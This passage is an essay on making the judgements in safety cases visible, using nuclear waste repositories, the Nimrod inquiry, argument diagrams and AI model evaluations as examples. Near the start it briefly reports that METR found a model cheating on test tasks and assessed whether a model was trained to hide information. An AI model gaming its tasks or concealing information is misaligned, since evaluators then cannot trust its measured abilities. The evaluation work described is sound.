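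METR nevertheless concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. This conclusion is a separate judgement and would need its own entry, because someone could accept METR's scoring rule and still doubt the trend. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts depends partly on how the testers worded the tasks.

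METR has also published something close to an assumption register. For its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed its key assumptions in a table beside OpenAI's assertions about them. One was that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide relevant information. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. A company's assurance about its own model is weaker evidence than an independent test, but the table at least shows readers which assumptions depend on OpenAI's word.

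## Writing the case so that the judgements can be seen

A register of judgements helps a reviewer who has time to work through it. Most other people will learn only about the judgements that the writer carries over into the main report, the summary or a brochure. The writer therefore has a good deal of power over what outsiders can question. Which judgements people notice depends partly on the writer's decisions about how many versions to produce, whether to draw the argument as a diagram, where to put the doubts and how to express confidence.

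### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) explains that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published his findings in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave concluded that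 preparing it with proper skill, care and attention would have saved the aircraft.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Some were in the writing, which was long, bureaucratic and obscure, and lost the main points in the detail. Others were in how the documents were produced. The armed forces routinely paid industry to produce them, the people who operated the equipment contributed too little, and authors assumed from the start that the equipment was safe. He recommended calling the documents "risk cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

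Clearer writing alone would not have prevented the Nimrod accident, because a short, clear safety case can omit a hot pipe as easily as a long one. The advice that a case should be "home-grown", which presumably means that the people responsible for the equipment should write it, may matter more than the advice on style. But air crew and mechanics are more likely to notice that a danger is missing if they can read the document. Haddon-Cave's claim that a better safety case would have prevented the accident is a well-informed judgement, but it comes from one inquiry into one aircraft.

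The new name does not seem to have caught on. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, lists a later military manual that still has "safety cases" in its title. The inquiry had more effect on institutions. DE&S, the British defence equipment organisation, counts the creation of an independent Military Aviation Authority among the inquiry's most significant results.

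Haddon-Cave's principles conflict with keeping a full register. A "document-lite" safety case has no room for dozens of entries about assumptions, but a reviewer can't trace a result without them. The usual solution is to write several documents for different readers.

### Documents in layers

In its 2017 guide to communicating safety cases, the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) warns that a very large document can seem like an attempt to overwhelm the reader. It suggests splitting the material into one part that brings together all the safety arguments as transparently as possible and another that gives a traceable route to the details. This route should end in a public collection of technical reports, and perhaps data, so that nobody suspects the developer of hiding something.

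Belgium's waste agency, ONDRAF/NIRAS, went further in 2013, when it filed a safety case written on four levels for a repository for short-lived radioactive waste at Dessel. The most accessible, Level 0, is a brochure in everyday language about the safety principles, the safety strategy and monitoring. The second level is a summary of the safety report, the third is for the regulator, and the fourth consists of detailed supporting reports.

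The brochure followed years of meetings with two local partnerships, one in Dessel and one in neighbouring Mol, each with 50 to 70 active members. Between October 2010 and December 2011, experts explained the parts of the safety case to them one by one, including earthquakes, aircraft crashes, and the scenarios and models used to work out how much radioactivity the repository could hold. The Mol partnership needed a second session on the waste inventory because the first had left people confused. Members also commented on drafts of publications such as the brochure.

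It is hard to say how well the brochure worked, because nobody measured how the wider public received it. A staff member at one partnership estimated that 90 per cent of the members present at the meetings understood 90 per cent of what they heard, but his estimate did not cover the brochure. The University of Antwerp's review of the project, which the NEA includes in its guide, points out that people who take part for years become semi-specialists. They are therefore poor stand-ins for newcomers. A member who has sat through three evenings on radiological capacity may not notice that a draft never explains the term. ONDRAF/NIRAS would have done well to show the draft to people who had attended none of the meetings.

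The Dutch research programme OPERA planned a similar set of documents for its first safety case, which examined long-term disposal without a particular site in mind. Jelgersma and Schröder (2016), in *Report on communicating Safety Case results*, recommend a technical report, a condensed version for a broader public and background information. They based this on a literature review, four case studies and interviews with three communication experts. They found little international guidance on communicating the content of a safety case, although official documents described it as having several audiences.

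Jelgersma and Schröder aim to increase the public's understanding of the safety case's "outcomes". A summary with that aim could easily report the results and leave out the choices behind them. But Jelgersma and Schröder also quote a 1999 definition under which a safety case should include a statement of confidence and acknowledge any unresolved issues. By that definition, a summary that omits the unresolved issues leaves out part of the safety case.

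Layers have two drawbacks. Each time a writer shortens the text, a judgement can drop out, and because the shortest layer is the most read, most readers will never know that the judgement existed. The layers can also contradict each other. For example, SKB's drilling dose is much higher in the summary of its report than in the detailed calculation, and a reader who compares the two figures cannot tell whether the difference comes from an error or a different assumption.

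Writers can use the ranking of assumptions by effect and weakness to choose what to keep. A judgement belongs in every layer, even the brochure, if changing it could reverse the conclusion. Judgements that would only alter a figure slightly can stay in the register. Numbering each entry and printing that number beside the matching sentence in the other layers would help readers find the details and writers find every sentence to correct when an entry changes.

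### Argument diagrams

Writers can also draw the argument. Most safety cases that use diagrams follow goal structuring notation (GSN), in which rectangles hold claims, called goals. A parallelogram beneath a goal describes the strategy for supporting it, which is usually to break it into smaller goals. Those goals are broken down in turn until each of the lowest ones rests on a circle that refers to a piece of evidence. Boxes at the side give the context, such as definitions, and ovals hold assumptions.

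Hawkins illustrates the notation with a hypothetical insulin pump. The top goal is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A context box defines "adequately safe" as having reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable, and another refers to the user's guide for the meaning of "routine use". The strategy is to address each credible hazard in turn, so the next row has three goals, one each for low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

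This makes some judgements easy to find. A patient who thinks that "as low as reasonably practicable" is too lenient can point to the box, whereas in a long report the same definition might appear once in an appendix. Omissions are much harder to spot. An earlier version of the example, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), had two further hazards, electric shock and allergic reactions to the pump's materials. Leaving them out of the later example was not a mistake, because it is deliberately simplified, but a reader who saw only its three hazards would have no reason to think of electric shock. The hazards were screened in the list that the diagram refers to.

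Definitions can hide choices too. The earlier example separates insulin the patient requested from insulin the pump delivers without a request. Some modern pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues note that the definition may not make clear which group a dose ordered by a hacker belongs to.

The lines between boxes also represent judgements. A line from three hazards to the top goal implies that dealing with those three is enough to make the pump safe. In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called the reason for such a step a warrant. Both of the common notations build on his model of argument, which also includes the data, the claim, the backing for the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably", and rebuttals (circumstances in which the claim might be false). A basic GSN diagram can show the data and claims clearly but represent the warrant only by a line, with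 no explanation.

The other common notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), gives the warrant more prominence. It puts an argument between a claim and its support to explain why the support is sufficient. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses CAE to set out an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It splits this into two claims, that the system would not make conventional attackers more capable and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Side claims support the steps in the argument, for example by stating that the evidence comes from a reliable source. One objection is that managers under pressure might ignore a shutdown procedure, and Barrett and colleagues can attach it to the side claim it threatens.

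Basic CAE has no separate symbol for context or assumptions, so writers have to put them in the wording of a claim or argument, where readers may overlook them. GSN is therefore better for drawing attention to definitions and assumptions, while CAE is better for showing why one claim follows from another. Neither notation can show a judgement that nobody recognised, and in both, a symbol labelled "test results" does not show how the testers scored the difficult cases.

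SCSC generally prefers diagrams to text alone. Its working group says that many people cannot write clearly, that cross-references interrupt an argument, and that readers may have to reread a passage several times to understand it. The group accepts that text can reach the widest audience cheaply. Its preference for diagrams is the consensus of experienced practitioners, and whether diagrams help non-specialists has to be tested by experiment. A sensible compromise would be to give reviewers the full diagram and the public a text that follows the same structure, perhaps with a drawing of the diagram's top two rows.

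### Separating safety from confidence

Many safety cases mix two kinds of argument. One explains why the system is safe, for example because an alarm sounds when the pump delivers too much insulin. The other explains why anyone should believe the first, for example because competent staff tested the alarm. Hawkins and colleagues argue that authors who mix them tend to include anything that might bear on safety. The document then rambles, and both authors and readers overlook its weaknesses.

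They propose writing two linked arguments. The safety argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must have a direct role in preventing or reducing a hazard. The confidence argument contains the reasons for believing the safety argument. An assurance claim point, drawn as a small black rectangle on a line in the diagram, marks each place where the two connect.

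These points can mark three kinds of assertion: that a set of smaller claims is enough to support a larger one, that a piece of context such as the hazard list is appropriate, and that the evidence is good enough for the claim it supports. In the confidence argument, the writer has to give grounds for each assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge and explain why they are acceptable. A gap may be acceptable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or because the gap hardly affects the rest of the safety argument.

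One assertion in the pump example is that the design document describes the actual pump. It might not if a patient had altered the device. The sample argument gives three reasons to discount this possibility: patients are generally responsible, nobody has reported tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The last reason is fairly strong, if someone has tested the checks. The absence of reports is weaker, because patients who tamper with their pumps may not tell the manufacturer. Readers can weigh each reason separately because all three appear alongside the assertion they support.

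Separation therefore helps reviewers by showing them the judgement that a doubt is small enough to accept, which authors might otherwise hide under more test reports. Hawkins and colleagues say that it made arguments clearer and the core safety argument shorter, but they base this on their own "preliminary experience". They also admit that a large case may have too many assertions to cover. Authors would then have to choose which ones to justify, and they should record that choice in the register too.

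The separation could mislead non-specialists, because someone who reads only the safety argument will see its claims without the doubts about them. A public summary should therefore draw on both arguments and put the most important doubt next to the claim it affects.

Hawkins has since added a stage in which writers stop after each step of the safety argument and look for challenges to it. A challenge may show that a claim is false, as when a supposedly impossible failure has already happened. Or it may show only that the evidence does not support the claim, which could still be true. Writers should tell readers which kind of challenge they have found, because a pump's failure in use is a reason to stop using it, but if the tests used the wrong version of the pump, that is only a reason to test again.

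### Ways of stating confidence

A safety case usually ends with a yes-or-no claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk, though its authors are rarely certain of it. Barrett and colleagues discuss how to convey this uncertainty to regulators and executives at AI companies, who decide whether to allow a system's release and may have little technical training. They recommend taking the same care with language when addressing the public.

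They distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. A weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day may have been right about such predictions 95 per cent of the time. That figure describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from the forecast. Likewise, a developer may have little confidence in the strong claim that a system poses no cyber risk, but more confidence in the weaker claim that serious harm is improbable. A writer who gives a percentage without saying whether it is a probability or a level of confidence will confuse readers.

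One format Barrett and colleagues discuss is a signed statement, which they take from Bloomfield and Rushby, who call it a "sentencing statement". An evaluator writes that in their judgement the system satisfies the claim, and gives reasons. They confirm that they understand the system and the importance of the decision, can follow the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, and have looked for doubts and biases. They also say what evidence could prove the claim wrong.

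This format shows judgement clearly because it names a person who made one. However, evaluators could soon start copying the approved phrases from one case to the next. The part about disproof is the hardest to fake because it has to mention something specific to the system. A company should publish that part in full even if it shortens the rest.

The visual summary rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. In Barrett and colleagues' sample, the numerical confidence is low, which they expect to prompt questions from the decision-maker. Those questions would be useful, but the ratings are themselves judgements, and a coloured symbol doesn't show who made them or why. The rating for scientific agreement is especially risky. Barrett and colleagues want it to reflect reviewers with different incentives, but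 those reviewers could still agree because they all learned the same method.

A one-page version of the case condenses the whole argument. Its writer has to decide which parts matter most to a given reader while staying true to the original. It can explain more than a set of ratings, but readers can't see what the writer left out. Of the three, it is probably the best for a journalist or a councillor, provided it includes the judgements that could reverse the conclusion.

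Numbers are hard to produce for any of these formats. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components. If the conclusion requires all seven to be sound, and they are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each. For 95 per cent overall, each component needs about 99.3 per cent, because 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. If the experts were 90 per cent sure of each component, the overall figure would be about 48 per cent, because 0.9^7 ≈ 0.48. A full safety case has many more components. Overall confidence would fall less if several separate arguments supported the same claim, since one could fail without undermining the conclusion.

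A high overall percentage should make readers suspicious unless the authors show how they reached it. If they can't justify a number, it would be more honest to name the weakest component and say what would strengthen it.

Barrett and colleagues recommend stating the chance of harm instead of the chance of avoiding it, because patients are more willing to accept a drug when told that 90 per cent of people have no side effects than when told that 10 per cent do. This is a sensible precaution for a developer, who has an interest in making the risk seem small. A neutral writer could give both figures. Barrett and colleagues also want writers to define "unacceptable risk", for instance as a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum of money or number of lives. Such a definition gives people a specific judgement to dispute instead of a vague reassurance.

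### Telling a story without trying to convert people

The NEA describes telling "a compelling story" as the essence of successful communication. The storyteller sets the scene, explains the problem and earlier attempts to solve it, and then makes a strong case that the present attempt will succeed. For a repository, the story begins with waste that already exists on the surface, where it needs guards and maintenance. It moves on to the fact that most countries with nuclear power prefer deep disposal, then to the local site, and finally to the reasons for expecting the repository to be safe.

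Later in the same guide, the NEA says that developers and regulators should be accurate providers of information, "not zealous missionaries out to convince or convert". The two pieces of advice are compatible if the story only sets the order in which the information is presented. People understand a safety case better when they know where the waste came from and what else the country considered. The British participants in the reactor dialogue asked for this kind of context. But a story in which every episode leads to the chosen site will make the conclusion seem inevitable, and a reader won't notice where the experts could have decided differently.

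The guide sometimes leans towards persuasion. It advises against illustrating safety with very cautious hypothetical values, because people may take them for a worst case that could really happen. Followed strictly, this advice would discourage SKB from publishing its drilling dose, which relies on a cautious assumption about the silver. The concern about misunderstanding is fair, but leaving out the figure would also hide the judgement. SKB could instead publish the dose with and without that assumption and explain the difference.

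An appendix on the abandoned American repository project at Yucca Mountain shows how easily an organisation can start trying to win people over instead of informing them. The US Department of Energy reports that more than 80 per cent of people surveyed after site tours felt more positive about the project, which measures their approval and not their understanding. It also describes holding six simultaneous public meetings in Nevada. The media and opposition groups chose not to take part, and the Department considered the arrangement effective, though it needed too many staff to be worth repeating. The people who attended may have had better conversations with the experts, but they missed hearing the critics' questions.

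Elsewhere the NEA gives better advice, telling writers to state what is known and unknown and not to suggest that every issue is resolved. It considers playing down disagreement among experts dishonest, and it warns against presentations that look too slick. A writer who follows this advice can still tell a story, but the story has to include the options the developer rejected, the disagreements and the open questions.

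Writers can check their account by asking whether it lets readers see how the decision could have been different. "We chose this site because the rock is stable" gives readers nothing to question. "We chose this site because we judged the rock stable on the evidence of these boreholes, and a large fracture between them would make us reconsider" gives the same reason but makes the judgement visible. The second version is less reassuring, so some developers will resist it.

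### One judgement written for three readers

For example, the invented AI company whose testers failed in all 60 trials called success by an untrained user "unlikely" in its register but never defined the word. Suppose it now decides that "unlikely" means a 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate of below 5 per cent.

Whether the claim passes then depends on the judgement that a persistent user makes ten attempts. The claim narrowly passes if the bound is 4.9 per cent, for a single attempt, but fails badly if it is 39 per cent, for ten. Even two attempts would raise the bound to 9.5 per cent. The company has to withdraw the claim for now, and should explain in each version of the text what would allow it to reinstate the claim.

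For the public, it could write:

> In 60 tests, nobody got enough help from the model to complete the dangerous task. But a determined person might try ten times, so we will not call success unlikely unless 60 people each try ten times and all fail.

An interested reader needs the reasons and the figures:

> Our testers made 60 attempts to complete the task with the model's help, and all of them failed. That is too few to rule out a success rate of up to 4.9 per cent per attempt. We assume that a determined user would try ten times, because nobody in a small pilot study tried more often. Over ten attempts, the chance of success could be as high as 39 per cent. We call an outcome unlikely only if we can rule out a chance of 5 per cent or more, so we cannot yet call success unlikely. One of our testers thinks people would learn from their failures, which could make the chance higher still.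 We would change our conclusion if 60 people made ten attempts each and all failed, or if we could reliably limit every user to one attempt.

A reviewer needs enough detail to check the calculation and find the person responsible:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | An untrained user is unlikely to succeed within ten attempts (95% upper bound below 5%) |
| Status | Withdrawn until further testing |
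| Judgement | A persistent user makes ten attempts, each independent and no more likely to succeed than a test trial |
| Owner | Head of testing |
| Basis | Small pilot study; no direct tests of repeated attempts |
| Calculation | No successes in 60 trials gives an upper bound of 4.9% for one attempt, 9.5% for two and 39% for ten |
| What would change the conclusion | 60 testers make ten attempts each and all fail (bound 4.9%); or 585 separate trials all fail, if attempts are independent; or a reliable limit of one attempt per user |
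| What would not be enough | The test with 60 testers, if one of them succeeds (bound 7.7%) |
| Dissent | One tester expects users to learn from failure, in which case the 585 separate trials would not settle the question |

The dissent affects which test the company should choose. Separate trials might be easier to arrange, but they can't show whether people learn from repeated attempts, as a test that gives each person ten tries could. The limit of one attempt per user would be cheaper than either test, but would work only if the company could stop people from opening new accounts.

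The public sentence leaves out the 39 per cent, the pilot study and the dissent. These omissions matter, but the sentence still gives the test result, the judgement and the condition for changing the conclusion. Its accuracy depends on the register, so whoever changes an entry there should also check the other versions. If the head of testing decided that a determined user would try 20 times, the public sentence would have to change on the same day.

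## Outside reviewers and public hearings

Even when a developer writes down a judgement clearly, most readers, like Goldman's novice, need someone else to test it for them. They also need to see the test, because otherwise they are taking the reviewer's word instead of the developer's.

Public hearings, peer review panels, permanent watchdogs and courts can all help make the judgements in a safety case visible to non-specialists. They differ in who pays, who picks the reviewers and what outsiders can see. These differences affect how easily a developer can capture a review, or bend it to its own interests.

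### Truth, legitimacy and authenticity

The RISCOM model, which gave the RISCOM II project its name, sets out what such a test should cover. It came from a pilot study that two Swedish regulators, the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) and SSI, launched in 1996. Andersson and colleagues trace it partly to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished strategic action, which aims at success, from communicative action, which aims at understanding. People trying to reach an understanding claim that their statements are true, that their proposals are legitimate by society's norms, and that they themselves are authentic, meaning honest and consistent in word and deed. They must be ready to defend each of these claims.

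None of these claims follows from the others. A developer may be right about the rock and still treat a municipality unfairly, and an honest engineer may be wrong. If everyone treats nuclear waste as a purely technical problem, the developer only has to show that it is applying the science correctly. Under the RISCOM model, people may also ask whether it is doing the right thing.

The model divides the debate about nuclear waste into at least four levels:

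- the nuclear system as a whole
- the management of the waste, such as the choice between deep disposal and surface storage
- the choice of a site
- expert investigations, including performance assessment

Andersson and colleagues illustrate the levels with a geologist who thinks an ice age could open large new fractures in the Swedish rock and damage a repository. Most of his colleagues think the existing fracture zones have been stable through many ice ages. To judge the truth of his claim, experts ask whether the evidence supports it. They can also ask whether he is following the norms of good geology, and whether anything besides science has influenced his position.

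People choosing a disposal method or a site want to know whether the repository will be safe after an ice age, and whether experts are describing their disagreement honestly. They also have to decide whether safety that far ahead should affect their choice, and how to choose while scientists disagree. These last two are questions of legitimacy, which geological research cannot settle.

The weakest part of the model is authenticity. Andersson and colleagues expect people who consider an organisation authentic to trust it more and demand less technical detail. They are probably right about how people react, but an organisation can sincerely believe a wrong assumption, and its sincerity would then discourage people from questioning that assumption.

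### Stretching the developer

"Stretching" means putting demanding questions to the developer from several sides, such as environmental groups, regulators and municipalities. It works if the developer discusses the questions internally and reconsiders its aims or methods as a result. Andersson and colleagues want people to stretch regulators and other official bodies too.

Posiva, the company planning the Finnish repository, at first proposed to assess only one basic option, disposal in Finnish bedrock, and did not explain clearly enough why it had left out the alternatives. After widespread criticism, the coordinating authority recommended a general analysis of alternatives, and Posiva included a comparison in its final report. But most residents followed the planning without taking an active stand, and Andersson and colleagues think environmental organisations could have made the public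 questioning of the plans more vigorous.

Bringing different people together is not enough, because a pleasant discussion may do very little to test anyone's assumptions. In three British dialogue experiments, each with 11 to 40 participants, members of the public talked with regulators, industry representatives or environmental groups. The participants tended to list the issues without going further. They also settled for an early consensus and resisted the facilitators' attempts to explore why they disagreed.

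A developer could also use dialogue to weaken its opponents while appearing to seek understanding. Andersson and colleagues therefore want a guardian with independent resources and public trust to protect the process, and they give this role to the regulator. That works only if people see the regulator as neutral. SOS-Tierp, a local group whose comments on SKB's research programme were summarised by SKI, regarded the regulators as a party to the process and asked the government to appoint an independent review body.

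### The transparency dilemma

The results of performance assessment affect the debate at every level of this scheme, because people use them to choose a disposal method and a site. But Andersson and colleagues argue that the process behind the results can become transparent only at the level of expert investigations, a problem they call the transparency dilemma.

A safety assessment has to meet scientific standards, so people at a public meeting cannot overrule specialists on a corrosion rate, for example. But specialists also settle questions that concern everyone else, and they can do their job properly without ever defending their choices to a wider audience.

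Andersson and colleagues think lay people cannot enter the expert debate directly, so they suggest that the guardian arrange for experts to question one another in seminars or "science courts". Even if a lay audience does not follow the chemistry, it can see which questions an expert avoids and what the experts still disagree about.

Public debates between experts are meant to build trust, but they could build unearned trust if the experts all share the same assumption. After each debate, it would help to publish a list of the points still in dispute and the evidence that would settle each one.

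The dilemma applies well to hundreds of small modelling choices, but less well to the averaging of doses or to assumptions like those the Cumbrian farmers criticised.

### The Swedish hearings of 2001

The project developed its own form of public hearing for the Swedish search for a repository site. Conventional hearings have a poor reputation, and *Design and Evaluation of Public Hearings for Swedish Site Selection* (Andersson, Wene and colleagues, 2003) lists the complaints. Organisers often hold hearings too late to change anything and mainly to satisfy a legal requirement. Few people get to speak, experts sit on a stage above the audience, and the setting encourages extreme positions. However, hearings can get a developer to give firm answers in public.

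SKB had just proposed where to carry out detailed site investigations, and the regulators, SKI and SSI, were reviewing its proposal. Swedish law did not require hearings at this stage, so the regulators could choose the format. They commissioned a method from two consultants, Kjell Andersson and Clas-Otto Wene. A working group that included SKB and the environment ministry prepared the hearings, and a reference group of local politicians and officials discussed its proposals. The regulators made the final decisions.

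The hearings took place in three regions in February 2001. In two of them, the organisers gave the first day to the disposal method and the second to the choice of site, so that the two levels of debate would not run together. (In Nyköping, the programme fitted into one afternoon and evening.)

On the first day, SKB and the regulators gave short presentations. Participants then worked in small groups to write questions, without SKB or the regulators in the room. A moderator put the questions to a panel from SKB and both regulators. This gave people time to think and let them challenge an expert without standing up in front of a crowd. The second day was closer to a traditional hearing, with questions from the moderators and the audience.

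About 200 people took part, and the groups wrote about 170 questions. The panel answered them at the hearings or in writing afterwards, and SKI published answers on its website.

### How well the hearings worked

Britt-Marie Drottz Sjöberg evaluated the hearings for SKI and SSI. She collected 122 questionnaires at the start and 123 at the end, then wrote to 70 participants about six months later and heard from 63 per cent of them. Most respondents were positive about the hearings and thought they had largely received answers. Their opinions hardly changed. Some complained that answers were vague, that there was too little time, and that the main organisations held similar views.

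Most participants already worked on the waste issue in some way through their municipalities, and few newcomers came. The hearings therefore show that informed local people can question a developer usefully, but they provide little evidence of how newcomers would have managed.

Drottz Sjöberg also asked participants how credible they found each organisation. The regulators scored highest and local critics' groups lowest. People who trusted the regulators tended to trust SKB and the municipal review bodies as well, so she called these organisations an "establishment cluster". In the northern region, ratings of SKB, the critics and the regulators accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in people's willingness to accept a local repository. In Småland, the ratings of SKB and the critics accounted for only 19 per cent. She suggests that trust matters more as the parties move further apart.

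This is awkward for a model in which the regulator is the guardian. If people see the regulator and the developer as one establishment, they have little reason to be reassured when one questions the other.

Andersson, Wene and their co-authors judged the format "quite successful", but all four were connected with it. Andersson and Wene designed the method, Drottz Sjöberg evaluated the hearings, and the fourth author worked for SKI. They admitted that the values behind the choices had remained mostly implicit, a serious shortcoming, since the model was meant to bring those values into the open. Participants' satisfaction is also a poor measure of stretching. Counting the answers that revealed an unstated assumption or led SKB to change something would be more informative.

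*The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate's Review Statement* describes a more modest purpose for the hearings, which was to help the municipalities understand SKB's programme and get answers. The hearings seem to have achieved that.

Anyone could ask a question at these hearings, but the regulators controlled the format and paid for the evaluation. Signs that a developer or regulator had captured such a hearing might include an agenda that left out awkward subjects, a moderator who accepted evasive replies, or a later review that ignored the questions. Andersson and colleagues propose a useful safeguard. The developer would answer questions at a first hearing, the regulator would publish a preliminary review, and the regulator would then answer questions about that review at a second hearing. Oskarshamn did something similar about six months later, when it held its own hearing with SKI and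 SSI.

Even a well-designed hearing depends on people being willing to come. In 2000, three representatives of the French state tried to consult residents near possible sites for an underground laboratory, but residents refused to meet them. The residents wanted to speak directly to the organisation proposing the laboratory, and suspected that the consultation was meant to win them over. Andersson and colleagues conclude that organisers should make the scientific debate public rather than try to make public discussion more scientific.

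### Rules for peer review

A hearing can expose a doubtful assumption, but someone still has to examine it in detail. In peer review, specialists who did not do the work assess it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1988 guidance, *Peer Review for High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, is still a good description of how to do this, and Wilmot and Galson considered it the most complete.

The guidance defines peer review as a documented, critical review by people who are independent of the work. Reviewers should examine the work's assumptions, calculations and methods, question its criteria for success, consider other interpretations of the evidence, and ask what would follow if the results were wrong. Checking the invented AI company's arithmetic would confirm its figure of 39 per cent, but a reviewer who followed this guidance would also ask why the company had assumed ten attempts,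 and whether 5 per cent was a sensible limit for calling success "unlikely".

Panel members should be at least as well qualified as the people who did the original work, and the panel should represent the major schools of thought. A reviewer must not have taken part in the work, supervised it, advised on it or reviewed it before. Reviewers should also be free enough from funding concerns to be impartial, but only "to the extent practical". This caveat matters in a small field, where the developer may have paid most of the qualified people at some time.

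Each panel member signs the report, which includes any dissenting statements and lists the reviewers' qualifications and any possible partiality. Wilmot and Galson also want a record of the panel's initial findings, the organisation's responses, the panel's opinion of those responses and any unresolved concerns.

If the organisation publishes its full exchange with the reviewers, non-specialists can see whether the reviewers accepted its answers. They learn much less from a final report stating only that the organisation has dealt with all comments.

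The developer often commissions and pays for the review. The American guidance also expects the review to run under the quality assurance programme of the organisation being reviewed, whose staff check that the panel follows the procedure. This is convenient, but it means the developer supervises its own critics. It would be safer for a regulator or a learned society to choose the panel, even if the developer paid. It is a warning sign if the same few people sit on every panel, if reports contain no dissent when the profession is divided, or if the panel's instructions leave out the most doubtful assumptions.

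The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made this kind of review compulsory for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in south-eastern New Mexico. The EPA's rule, *Peer review*, required the US Department of Energy to document peer reviews of the department's conceptual models, waste analysis and evaluation of engineered barriers. Public consultation usually leaves these choices of method to specialists. Peer review panels disband once they finish their task, but WIPP also had a permanent outside reviewer.

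### New Mexico's Environmental Evaluation Group

WIPP holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme that contains elements heavier than uranium, such as plutonium. The Environmental Evaluation Group (EEG) was set up to assess the project's effects on health and the environment for the people of New Mexico. The EEG says it began in 1978 with money the Department of Energy gave the state. A state environmental agency administered it at first, and Congress moved it to the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology in the defence authorisation act for 1989.

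The developer therefore paid for the group that reviewed its work. But according to the Southwest Research and Information Center's *Environmental Evaluation Group Archives*, the Department did not choose the group's staff, decide which issues it studied or approve its reports before publication. These three protections matter more than the source of the money. A funder that controls which issues are studied can keep reviewers from examining a weak assumption without editing their reports.

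The group published its analyses and reported regularly to committees of the state legislature. Residents who could not follow a report on salt and brine could at least hear elected representatives question the people who wrote it. Robert Neill, who had directed the group for more than two decades, argues in *Essential Elements of a State Technical Review and Lessons Unlearned on RAWD* (2010) that such a group needs senior, knowledgeable staff from several disciplines who are neither for nor against the project and need nobody's approval to publish.

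Neill and Chaturvedi, in *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, credit the group with large improvements in the geological and hydrological data and modelling. They also say the group had the repository moved to an area more likely to remain intact over the long term. If so, it influenced both the method and the location, which few public consultations have done. However, both worked for the group, and the Department may have had other reasons for the changes.

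The group also kept examining the project as it approached opening. In March 1998, it published a separate assessment of whether WIPP met the federal rules, *Evaluation of the WIPP Project's Compliance with the EPA Radiation Protection Standards* (Neill, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 1998). The EPA certified the repository two months later, but the group continued to list problems that it thought the Department should resolve before waste arrived, which a captured reviewer would have been less likely to do.

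WIPP opened in 1999. New Mexico never firmly opposed it, and governments of both parties have renewed its operating permit, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2025) at Columbia University. Nobody can say whether the state would have done the same without the group.

The group disbanded in 2004, while the repository was still receiving waste. Its independence had protected its reports, but a body that depends on one funder can close even if no one interferes with its work. Ten years later, a few weeks after a release of radioactive material at the plant, Neill told the local radio station KUNM that officials were doing too little to inform New Mexicans and that the Department should be available to answer detailed questions (*WIPP*, 2014). A more secure arrangement would guarantee the reviewer's funding for as long as the repository operates, perhaps through a levy that the developer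 can't withdraw.

### Copper corrosion and the Swedish court

Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel led to a much more open dispute about method. SKB's design depends on canisters with a copper shell five centimetres thick. Deep groundwater contains almost no oxygen, and according to standard chemistry, copper hardly corrodes in pure water without oxygen. SKB therefore expected other substances in the groundwater, mainly sulphide, to cause most of the long-term damage.

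Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion researcher at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, challenged this in 1986. He reported that copper in oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen, which suggested that the water itself was corroding the copper. He and his colleague Peter Szakálos later argued this case against SKB. Other researchers questioned where the hydrogen had come from and whether any reaction would soon stop. Both sides also had to judge how far an experiment lasting months or years could predict the state of a canister after 100,000 years.

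In November 2009, the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, which advises the government, held a workshop for the opposing scientists and an international panel. The workshop resembled the expert debates that the RISCOM researchers had recommended. It made it harder to describe the question as settled, though the dispute continued.

In 2011, SKB applied for permission to build the repository. The Land and Environment Court in Nacka, near Stockholm, held its main hearing over several weeks in autumn 2017. The court's members included technical specialists as well as lawyers. SKB, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, researchers and environmental organisations argued about corrosion before the court, and the public could attend.

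On 23 January 2018, the court advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB could show that it would be safe in the long term despite the uncertainties about the canister. It named five of them:

- corrosion in oxygen-free water
- pitting caused by sulphide
- cracking caused by sulphide in copper under stress
- hydrogen making the copper brittle
- the effect of radiation on pitting, cracking and brittleness

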